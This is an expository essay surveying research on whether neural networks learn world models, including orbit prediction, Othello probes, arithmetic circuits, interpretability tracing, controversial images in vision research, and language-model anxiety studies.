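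They also tested three general-purpose language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions along an orbit and the force at ten of them, without labelling the ten values as forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor, although their training text would have included Newton's law. These models are now several generations old, but the result shows that a model can be trained on text about a law and still not apply it to unlabelled numbers.

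### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state of a solar system. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from small data sets. They first specify a possible world model by listing the states and the inputs that lead to each one. They then create many small data sets in which the output depends only on the state, for example by giving each state a random label of 0 or 1. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each data set and record its predictions for new inputs.

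If the network has learned the world model, its predictions should depend on the state. Two measures capture this:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB stands for the inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB for the inductive bias towards distinguishing state.

Suppose a lamp is off at first, and each press of a button switches it on or off. The input is the number of presses, and the state is whether the lamp ends up on or off. There are four equally likely ways to label the two states. A learner sees the labels for one press, which leaves the lamp on, and ten presses, which leave it off. It must then predict the labels for two, three, eight and nine presses. One learner tracks whether the lamp is on. Another goes by whether the number of presses is small or large, so it gives two and three presses the same label as one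 press, and eight and nine presses the same label as ten.

| Label for on, label for off | Predictions of the learner that tracks the lamp | Predictions of the learner that goes by length |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Two and eight presses both leave the lamp off, and three and nine both leave it on. The learner that tracks the lamp always gives the same prediction for both inputs in each pair, so its R-IB is 1. The two states receive the same label half the time, so its predictions for inputs with different states agree half the time. Its D-IB is therefore 0.5, the correct value for this world.

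The learner that goes by length gives two and eight presses the same prediction only half the time, and likewise for three and nine, so its R-IB is 0.5. Of the four pairs with different states, it always gives both members the same prediction in two pairs (two and three, eight and nine) and does so half the time in the other two. The average is 0.75, so its D-IB is 0.25. A learner that always predicted 0 would have a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, which is why the probe needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

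The states of a solar system vary continuously, so for orbits they used a version of the probe that compares the network's predictions with the oracle's. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. It also did poorly in an easier test with only two bodies of similar mass, where it had already seen part of each test orbit.

### Steps along a line and moves in Othello

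Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to two other worlds. The first, which they call a lattice, is a line of five positions. A walker can step left, step right or stay, but cannot step off either end. The second is the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

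The researchers trained five types of network to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves. On the lattice, the networks' top predictions were always legal moves, and in Othello they were legal at least 99% of the time. For comparison, the researchers also ran the probe on untrained networks, which started from random parameters and had never seen a game. These are the scores for three of the types:

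| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

LSTM and Mamba-2 networks process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary, which suits following a walker. A transformer instead looks back over the whole sequence.

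On the lattice, training on moves brought most types of network closer to the true world model. In Othello, it lowered the D-IB of all five types, so the trained networks were more likely to treat different boards alike. But the high D-IB of some untrained networks is little evidence that they distinguish boards well, because a network with scattered predictions tends to give different answers whether the boards are different or the same.

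The trained networks seem to have grouped boards by their legal moves. On the five-position lattice, the walker has the same three options at each of the middle positions, so a network can predict legal moves without telling these positions apart. Many different Othello boards also allow the same moves. For pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, the trained transformer's D-IB was 0.458, compared with 0.625 for other pairs, and the other network types showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got some squares wrong, but its board often had the same legal moves as the true one. This is to be expected, because training rewarded only distinctions that affect legal moves.

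Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to predict which colour had more discs. The transformer was right 96% of the time if it had first trained on moves, and 75% if it had not. Its probe scores had not risen with training, so a low probe score is compatible with useful knowledge of the board. The Othello probe also covered a very small part of the game, because it used only 210 openings, which contained the same ten moves in different orders.

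### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed to find Newton's law. One problem was how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network started training with no information that neighbouring bins were close together. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from the network's learned representations of the bins with an R² of only 0.86. A network with such an inaccurate map of space can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance. In a simpler experiment, doubling the number of bins required roughly 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

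They therefore gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then accumulated as the network predicted one position after another, and its predictions often put the planet in the sun or far out in space. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this, presumably because the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary coordinates predicted better than networks that used bins.

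The last change was to limit how many past positions the network could see. Newton's laws require only two, as this approximation shows:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0). Its acceleration towards the sun is 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is its true next position to three decimal places.

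To find out what a network represents, Liu and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the activity of a network's units:

estimate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁ is the activity of the first unit, and so on. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit some examples, and usually test the probe on others. Liu and colleagues probed for the force and for quantities that describe an ellipse, such as its length, its width and the direction it points.

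| | Two past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Prediction error | Higher | Lower |

The network given two positions represented Newton's force almost perfectly, while the network given 100 represented Kepler's ellipse and predicted better. Liu and colleagues explain that the ellipse is less sensitive to noise. In the approximation above, if the two positions have independent errors of typical size e, then 2 × current position − previous position has a typical error of √5 × e, or about 2.2e. In an ellipse fitted to 100 points, many of the errors cancel out.

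The more accurate model therefore need not be the one that has learned the deeper law. Selecting between these two networks by accuracy would favor the one that relies on ellipses. Ellipses describe the orbits in this world correctly, but only because of the force, and they would stop doing so if, for instance, a second star passed close by. Liu and colleagues expect that a network with Newton's law would perform much better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

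Liu and colleagues' results are also a weaker reply to Vafa and colleagues than they first appear. Every sun in their data had the same mass, whereas the masses varied in Vafa and colleagues' data. With varying masses, two positions are not enough to predict the third, because a heavier star bends the same path more sharply. Liu and colleagues also looked for force inside the network but did not fine-tune it to predict force, so we do not know whether it would have passed the original test. By limiting the network to two positions, they also gave it part of Newton's physics, namely that the future depends only on the present position and velocity.

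### Information that a network contains and information that it uses

A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. For example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied linear probes to an untrained transformer that received lists of Othello moves. The probes identified the contents of about 73% of the squares, whereas always guessing "empty" would have been right for 53%. Some information about the moves survives even in random activity, but the network made no use of it, and 93% of its predicted moves were illegal.

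Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it neither a board nor the rules, but only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. To check whether it had memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

Linear probes on the trained network could identify the colour or emptiness of only about 80% of the squares. A nonlinear probe, which is a small neural network, got over 98% right. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a nonlinear probe might be computing the board state rather than reading it from the network. Nonlinear probes on the untrained network got only about 75% right, which is evidence against this.

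Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, provided stronger evidence by probing for whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than whether it was black or white. Linear probes then got up to 99.6% of the squares right, compared with 75% for colours.

Whether a linear probe can read the disc colours depends on how the network codes them. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black when m × p is 1 and white when m × p is −1. A linear probe would need a weighted sum w₁m + w₂p + b that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For black discs, (m, p) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the weighted sums for these two cases add up to 2b, so b must be positive. The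 sums for the two white cases also add up to 2b, so b must be negative, which means no such probe exists. A network could therefore represent m and p perfectly and still appear to lack the colours when tested with a linear probe.

High accuracy may also be less impressive than it looks, because many squares are easy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probe with a baseline that knows where discs have been placed but ignores every change of colour. It calculates how much of the possible improvement the probe achieves:

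(accuracy of probe − accuracy of baseline) / (1 − accuracy of baseline)

The linear probe achieves 92% of it, so the trained network represents the effect of the captures. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a single-layer Othello network.

### Changing the board inside the network

To find out whether a network uses a representation, researchers can change it and see what happens. Nanda and colleagues did this with the direction d that their probe had found for, say, "this disc is mine". They added a multiple of it to the network's activity x:

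x′ = x + αd

This changes the board inside the network without changing the list of moves. If the network uses that board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues counted as errors the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included. Relative to the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the change to its activity and 0.10 with it.

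Li and colleagues had earlier obtained similar results with a more complicated method. On boards that no legal game could produce, their method reduced the average error from 2.59 to 0.06. This is a particularly severe test of whether the network uses the board, because the training data contained no such positions, so the network could not have memorised the answers.

The network's internal board explains only part of how it predicts legal moves. If the network always worked out the board first, the board should be complete in an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about the middle of the game onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found that the network had worked out the legal moves before the board was complete, and this became more common as more squares were filled. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough near the end, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves.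 But changing the internal board still changed the predictions in late positions, so the network probably uses several methods at once.

Other researchers disagree about how orderly these methods are. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work as showing that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues cite another analysis that found a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules of thumb. The two accounts may be compatible, since a network could represent the board and then apply many small rules to it.

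The interventions show that an Othello network uses the board to predict moves, the task it was trained on. The inductive bias probe tests whether the network also uses the board when it learns a new task from a few examples, and the results suggested that it does not. Both findings can be true because they concern different tasks.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that the Othello work supports the conclusion that "LLMs build world models", and he connected this to a qualified claim that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the interventions show that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it in prediction. If this is all that "understanding" means, the network understands Othello boards. But the paper argues that calling the representation a world model does not justify any broader claim, such as that a system that uses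 a model of one world can acquire a model of another.

### How language models do arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used similar methods to study how four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, solve short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They wanted to know whether the models used a general method, such as working in columns, or had memorised a table of answers.

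They first looked for the parts of the model that affect its answers. They ran the model on one problem, replaced the activity of a single part with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. This identified a small set of parts, called a circuit. When they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average, the circuit retained 96% of the model's performance by their measure. In the later layers of the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough.

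Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active in subtraction problems when the answer is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the answers in that range slightly more likely. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule of the types they had defined.

The rules combine like votes. In a simplified example, suppose one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers that end in 8, and a third boosts answers from 154 to 162. For 226 − 68, the correct answer, 158, gets three votes, while 160 and 168 get two each. The model therefore answers 158, although no single neuron has calculated it.

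Nikankin and colleagues tested this explanation by switching off neurons. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. Accuracy stayed above zero because the other rules still contributed. The researchers also chose which neurons to disable for a problem using only the rules that fitted it. This lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of important neurons whose rules did not fit. The researchers could therefore use the explanation to predict which problems the model would get wrong, and the experiments could have contradicted that prediction.

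They concluded that the models use neither a general algorithm nor pure memorisation. The models' method can work for problems that were not in the training data, but it is not reliable for all numbers. When the smaller Llama model made mistakes, it had plenty of relevant neurons, but on average they supported the correct answer slightly less strongly.

Models designed differently might have learned a different method. These models process 226 as a single unit, without the separate digits that the column method requires. The small networks of Papazov and colleagues process one digit at a time, and did learn the column method. Nikankin and colleagues also studied only immediate answers. A model that writes out its working could follow the column method on the page even if its neurons rely on rules of thumb for each step. Nikankin and colleagues also note that they looked for rules that people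 can recognise, so they may have missed others.

### Tracing a chain of reasoning

The neurons of large language models often respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, by training a replacement model to imitate parts of it with 30 million "features". Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then traced how the features affected one another as the model responded to a prompt.

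The model correctly completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The tracing suggested that it did both, with a two-step path alongside a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

To check the two-step path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A shortcut from Dallas to Austin cannot explain this, so the state features must have influenced the choice of capital. The researchers labelled and grouped their features before measuring the effects of such changes, which left them less freedom to adjust the explanation to the results.

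This shows that a large language model can combine two facts internally, but not how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, they had traced only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement model also imitates the original imperfectly, so a path in one may not exist in the other. The most convincing evidence is therefore a change in the original model's answer, as in the California experiment.

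### From small worlds to general systems

Researchers can explain much of what a network does when it is trained in a small world, but they have not managed this for the leading language models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

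One reason for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier versions of Claude. Researchers therefore have to rely more on a model's internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move at Google DeepMind, from ambitious efforts to reverse-engineer networks to more practical problems.

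Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a new way to read concepts from a model's middle layers. In their preliminary tests, it identified the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did. But as with the Othello probes, researchers still need to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses those concepts.

Some researchers are more optimistic about a full explanation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published by the company Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. It says neurons in early networks seemed confusing mainly because the networks had fixable design problems and research tools were weak. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. A reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026),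 finds Goodfire's work interesting. Part of the evidence is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a certain type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. But the reply notes that researchers wanted to explain these models partly because they can behave in new ways in unexpected situations. An average over ordinary text may reveal little about such situations. Even if each neuron has a clear role, explaining how millions of them produce an answer is a further task, as the arithmetic example suggests.

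Researchers studying general systems also lack the main advantage of small worlds, knowing what to look for. Vafa and colleagues had to specify the states before they could test for them, and Liu and colleagues knew to probe for force and ellipses. Nobody can list all the states that matter in a conversation about medicine or law. If a probe for one proposed principle fails, the system may be using another good principle that no one has thought of. It may also be using the proposed principle in a form the probe cannot detect, as happened with the colours of Othello discs.

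The Othello network shows that training on prediction can produce more than a list of surface patterns, and the orbit network shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without learning the underlying law. We can't infer from either result which outcome is more common in large models, whose training data are far more varied and include explanations of many laws as well as examples of them.

Researchers therefore need to test large models directly. In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models that process both images and text on physics. The models did reasonably well on common-sense questions about physical scenes but struggled with Newtonian quantities such as forces. These results are evidence about the models' ability, but they don't show why the models fail. A model could apply Newton's law correctly and still get the force wrong because it misjudged the distances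 in a picture. In the orbit experiments, Vafa and colleagues could give an oracle the true positions and masses and check that the law followed from them. A similar control for pictures would be to give the model the correct measurements as text and check whether it calculates the right force.

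## Tests on which rival explanations disagree

Researchers can compare two vision networks that do equally well on ordinary images by finding images on which the networks disagree and asking people what they see. Nobody knows the rules by which people recognise objects, so researchers cannot check a vision network against those rules, as they can check a network that plays Othello against the rules of the game.

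Accurate networks agree on most ordinary images even if they work in different ways. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, give the example of telling pets from wild animals. Owners usually photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so a network could learn to classify the animals by traces the camera leaves in the picture. It would usually agree with people, and might even be more accurate than a network that uses the same features of the animals as people do.

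### Controversial images

A controversial stimulus is an image that two models classify in clearly different ways. People cannot agree with both models, so their answers must count against at least one. To make such an image, Golan and colleagues started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise a score. If model A is to see a 7 and model B a 3, the score is:

score = min{A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7)}

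Here A(7) is the probability model A gives that the image contains a 7, and the other terms are defined in the same way. Suppose A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 7. The four numbers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the score is 0.7. Golan and colleagues wanted a score of at least 0.75, so the search would continue, mainly by making B less confident that the image contains a 7. If both models were sure it contained a 7, the last number would be close to zero, and so would the score.

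Controversial images are related to adversarial examples, which are images designed to make a model give a wrong answer. To design an adversarial example, researchers need to know the right answer. They usually start with a labeled image and assume that a tiny change won't alter the correct label. This assumption can fail for larger changes. If the changes turn a 3 into something that people also see as a 7, a model that answers 7 is correct. Researchers can search for controversial images without knowing the right answer, because people supply it afterwards. An adversarial example may also fool two models in the same way, and then it can't show which model is more like people.

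### Which models agreed with people

Golan and colleagues compared nine models that classify handwritten digits and seven that classify small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and horses. Most were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to label images. Generative models also learn what the images in each class look like. One generative digit model, for example, has a separate network for each digit and chooses the digit whose network assigns the image the highest probability.

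Thirty people rated 720 controversial digits and 100 ordinary ones. Another 60 people, in two groups, each rated 420 controversial photographs and 60 ordinary ones. For every image, they judged how likely it was that each of the ten classes was present, and they could say that several were present or none. The researchers scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over people:

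| | Handwritten digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Best | A generative network for each digit | A network that learned both to classify images and to model them |
| Next | A simple generative model that compares pixels, a network that reconstructs the digit, and a network trained on adversarial examples | Two networks trained on adversarial examples |
| Lowest | Five other discriminative networks | Three other discriminative networks, then the pixel-comparing model |

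Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may include a generative process. The best evidence comes from the photographs, where the network that best predicted human judgments had the same architecture as a discriminative network that did badly. The two were trained differently, although the better one also adjusted its representation of each image before classifying it. Being generative was not enough, since the pixel-comparing model is also generative and came last on photographs.

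The ranking also depends on the mixture of images, about 88% of which were controversial. On ordinary digits alone, the discriminative networks predicted people's ratings better than the two generative models did, and on ordinary photographs a discriminative network did best. A correct model of human recognition should do best on both controversial and ordinary images, but no model did. All the models also fell short of the noise ceiling, meaning that the average ratings of other people predicted a person's ratings better than any model did. The researchers tested only one trained copy of each model, and another copy might have made different mistakes.

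People usually saw nothing recognizable in images generated to make two ordinary discriminative networks disagree, which counted against both networks. This illustrates Duhem's point that refuting one hypothesis does not prove its rival.

### Rearranged parts

A flaw that two networks share won't make them disagree, so a search for controversial images may miss it. Psychological experiments can help because they suggest what to change in the images. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that Hummel and Stankiewicz published in 1996. People learned to identify objects made of connected lines and then saw two kinds of altered object. In a relational variant, one line moved from above its neighbour to below it, or vice versa. In a pixel variant, two lines moved, which changed more of the image but kept every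 line above or below the same neighbours.

In five experiments, people often mistook pixel variants for the originals but rarely mistook relational variants for them. Someone who compared the images point by point would confuse the relational variants with the originals more often than the pixel variants. Networks that had learned the same objects mistook both kinds of variant for the originals.

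In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation that relations between parts are so useful for telling objects apart that any system that learns to classify objects becomes sensitive to them. In their experiments, the number of relational changes best predicted people's responses, but networks were equally sensitive to all changes. The researchers then trained networks on objects that could be told apart only by these relations. This training did not make the networks more sensitive to relations in general.

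These results are strong evidence that learning to classify was not enough for networks of this kind. Malhotra and colleagues also propose that people work out what the object itself is like and interpret a changed relation as a change to the object. The evidence for this is weaker because other explanations of people's sensitivity to relations could predict the same results.

Bowers and colleagues argue that the field rarely runs such experiments and relies too much on benchmarks. Brain-Score, for example, ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. One of the studies it uses included both photographs and line drawings. Comparing results for the two can show how much a network depends on shape, but Brain-Score averages them, so its scores don't reflect this comparison. CORnet-S, which some researchers had described as one of the best models of human vision, classifies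 objects largely by texture, whereas people rely on shape. A network called PredNet reproduces several psychological findings better than standard networks do, but it ranked 177th out of 216 on Brain-Score.

*On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (2023) partly blames peer review, because reviewers prefer findings of similarity between networks and people. In a comment on *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Bowers cites *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox that turns psychological experiments into tests for networks. Its relational test measures how similar a network's internal activity is for an original object and each variant. If the network is like people, the similarity should be greater for variants that keep the same relations. Bowers says that conferences rejected the toolbox three times, objecting, for example, that it remained unclear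 how to improve the networks.

A few rejections are not enough to show a bias across the field. Bowers himself mentions a recent Brain-Score competition for tests that make models fail. Kriegeskorte, a prominent defender of neural networks as models of the brain, helped develop the controversial images, which are also a severe test.

### What is on trial

A failed test can count against a particular trained network, the recipe that produced it, or its architecture. The recipe includes the training data, the objective and the learning rule, and the architecture is the way the units connect. Each claim needs different evidence:

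| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| This trained network responds as people do | A reliable failure by this network |
| This recipe produces networks that respond as people do | Failures by many copies with different random starting points |
| This architecture can learn to respond as people do | Failures with many different recipes |
| Some neural network could respond as people do | No experiment can refute this |

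The last row is the main point of *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a reply to Bowers and colleagues. In theory, a neural network can approximate any process that unfolds over time, including whatever the brain does, so the reply describes networks as a language for stating hypotheses. The failure of some networks is therefore not a good reason to reject all of them. Because this language is not itself a theory of vision, the success of one network also doesn't confirm a general theory that people are like neural networks. A claim that people work like a network needs to specify which network, or which recipe, they resemble.

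When a network fails a test, the cause may be its training rather than its architecture. Puebla and Bowers trained networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, a task that people find trivial. The networks failed on most kinds of image that differed from the training images. A network designed for reasoning about relations still failed on some kinds after training on all the others. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports success with a standard architecture and meta-learning, in which a network practises many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. The earlier failures therefore seem to have come from the training method rather than from an inability of these architectures to learn the relation. Linsley and Serre (2023) make a similar argument about the field's problems in general in *Fixing the problems of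 deep neural networks will require better training data*, and also call for better learning algorithms.

Three-dimensional shape is another example. *Approaching human 3D shape perception* (2023) describes people as far better than standard networks at matching objects seen from different viewpoints. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, then matched human accuracy for the first time, using networks trained on sequences of images from several viewpoints and information about the viewer's movement. This refutes the view that neural networks cannot reach human accuracy on such tests. The earlier networks may still have been poor models of people, and equal accuracy does not show that the new ones use the same principles as people.

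Centaur's superhuman digit span likewise counts against the published model, but it is weak evidence about what other language models could do.

### Retraining after a failure

Geirhos and colleagues found in 2019 that networks rely heavily on texture. They made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People call this a cat, but one network called it an elephant with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. Networks later trained on images in which texture no longer indicated the category relied more on shape. Golan, Taylor and colleagues cite this work in their reply as an example of how failures lead to improvements.

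The new networks are better, but their answers to pictures like the cat are now an accommodation. A network that prefers shape in general, as people do, would pass the test, but so would one that has only learned to ignore texture. Since both explanations predict success, the Bayes factor between them is close to 1.

Researchers can separate the rival explanations by pitting shape against another feature. Bowers and colleagues describe experiments in which people and networks learned to classify unfamiliar objects. The objects in each category shared a shape and one other feature, such as a coloured segment or a patch in a fixed position. People relied on shape, and *Feature blindness* reports that they could not learn to use the patch or the coloured segment even when the experimenters pointed it out. The networks relied on these features instead of shape, even if they had first learned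 to prefer shape over texture. This remained true when the researchers froze 49 of the network's 50 layers so that the new training could not change them. Learning to prefer shape over texture had not given the networks a general, human-like preference for shape.

This was an informative test because the repair had not been designed to pass it. If researchers now retrain the networks on patches and coloured segments, they will need another test. To keep a test predictive, they should fix the following before they see any results:

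- the trained network, or the recipe and the number of copies if the recipe is on trial
- the test images, or the rule for generating them
- the measure of agreement with people
- the result that would count as a failure

Researchers should also report every version they try. If a laboratory trains 20 versions of a network and mentions only the one that passed, that version may have passed by luck. The study that searched many infant experiences for links to later traits had the same problem.

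### The neuroconnectionist reply

In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) defend this cycle of failure and repair. They call the use of neural networks to model behaviour and brain activity "neuroconnectionism", and propose to judge it by its progress over time, as Lakatos judged research programmes. In Lakatos's terms, its hard core is the idea that such networks are the best way to understand the brain's computations. Particular networks belong to the protective belt, so researchers can replace them without giving up the core.

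On this view, failures are "signposts, not roadblocks". If tiny changes to an image fool a network but not a person, the network lacks something that makes human vision more robust, and researchers should try to find out what it is. Doerig and colleagues give several examples of failures that later networks fixed. Early networks passed information in only one direction and could not reproduce how brain activity develops over time, but networks with feedback connections could. Early networks also needed huge numbers of labelled images, unlike children, but newer ones that learn without labels match brain activity about as well.

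These repairs produced better models, but Lakatos also required successful new predictions. Doerig and colleagues also give examples of these. Researchers have used networks to design images that make chosen neurons fire more strongly than natural images do. Bao and colleagues used a network to arrange objects along a few dimensions. The arrangement also described how cells in a monkey's visual cortex respond to objects, including cells in areas where nobody had found a clear preference. These predictions could easily have failed, so their success is good evidence of progress in explaining what visual neurons respond to, but much weaker evidence that networks combine the parts of an object as people do.

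Bowers and colleagues are right that a high benchmark score cannot settle whether a model captures the underlying capacity. Doerig and colleagues themselves report that improvements on engineering tasks no longer make networks better at predicting the firing of neurons. Agreement between networks and the brain has been falling for years when measured in a way that accounts for the order of the brain's processing stages. But the claim that networks explain almost no psychological findings describes the networks of 2022, and at least two of the listed failures, on same-different judgements and three-dimensional shape, no longer hold for every network.

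The critics' preferred theories also have to face difficult tests. Love and Mok (2023) complain in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux* that Bowers and colleagues would replace models that can recognise objects to some extent with toy models and a checklist. Many psychological theories cannot take a photograph as input, so they cannot be tested on whether they classify one correctly. But networks do not always do better when the two can be compared directly. In one study of which unfamiliar three-dimensional objects look alike, the best network matched people's judgements 64% of the time, and a Bayesian model matched them 87% of the time. Guessing would score 50%.

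The two sides can both be right because they are mostly judging different things. One failure in the relational experiments is enough to reject the claim that a certain network recognises objects as people do, but the research programme may still be worth pursuing. The danger is that supporters use the programme's promise to protect a particular model. Since a network can in principle implement any mechanism, they can always propose another one. Fair assessments of progress should therefore give most weight to predictions researchers made before the relevant repairs.

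### Predictions that a model could find in its training text

A prediction that is new to researchers may already be in a language model's training data. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses a study in which GPT-4 filled in an anxiety questionnaire. Its answers indicated little or no anxiety at first, and high anxiety after it received a story about a traumatic event. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the score fell partway back. Another group has proposed using language models to try out psychological treatments before testing them on patients.

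GPT-4 might have entered a state like anxiety, which the exercise relieved. But its training text includes textbooks, questionnaires and first-person reports, so it could also have worked out how someone would answer after reading these texts. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation. It doesn't require the model to have memorised the experiment, and it might also explain some of Centaur's successes.

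They propose to test it with a forecast. At least two language models from other developers receive the same texts and a description of the questionnaire, and predict how a person and a model would score after reading the texts. The researchers decide beforehand how close a forecast must be to count as correct, and vary the wording of the request. If the forecasts predict the change, the experiment cannot distinguish a psychological state from extrapolation. If they fail to predict it and the change recurs in repeated runs, researchers should look inside the model for its cause.

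Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall in the anxiety study. The models reported no knowledge of the study, but such reports are not always reliable. When Claude took the test itself, the relaxation texts lowered its score more than any model had predicted, and repeated runs showed the same effect. Schulz and Scheuber treat this as a reason to investigate Claude's internal activity, not as evidence that it had been anxious.

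A correct forecast does not show that GPT-4 lacked such a state either, since a model with one might give the same answers. The method will therefore discard some correct predictions. Schulz and Scheuber accept this because they think making a false claim about a human process is worse.

A forecast is less useful when training has changed the model's weights, because there is no short text to show the forecasters. Researchers can instead take a copy of the model from before the training and give it the training examples, or a description of them, as text. If this "told copy" shows the same change as the trained model, the training may have done no more than a description would. If it doesn't, researchers must check that the copy can use such descriptions at all.

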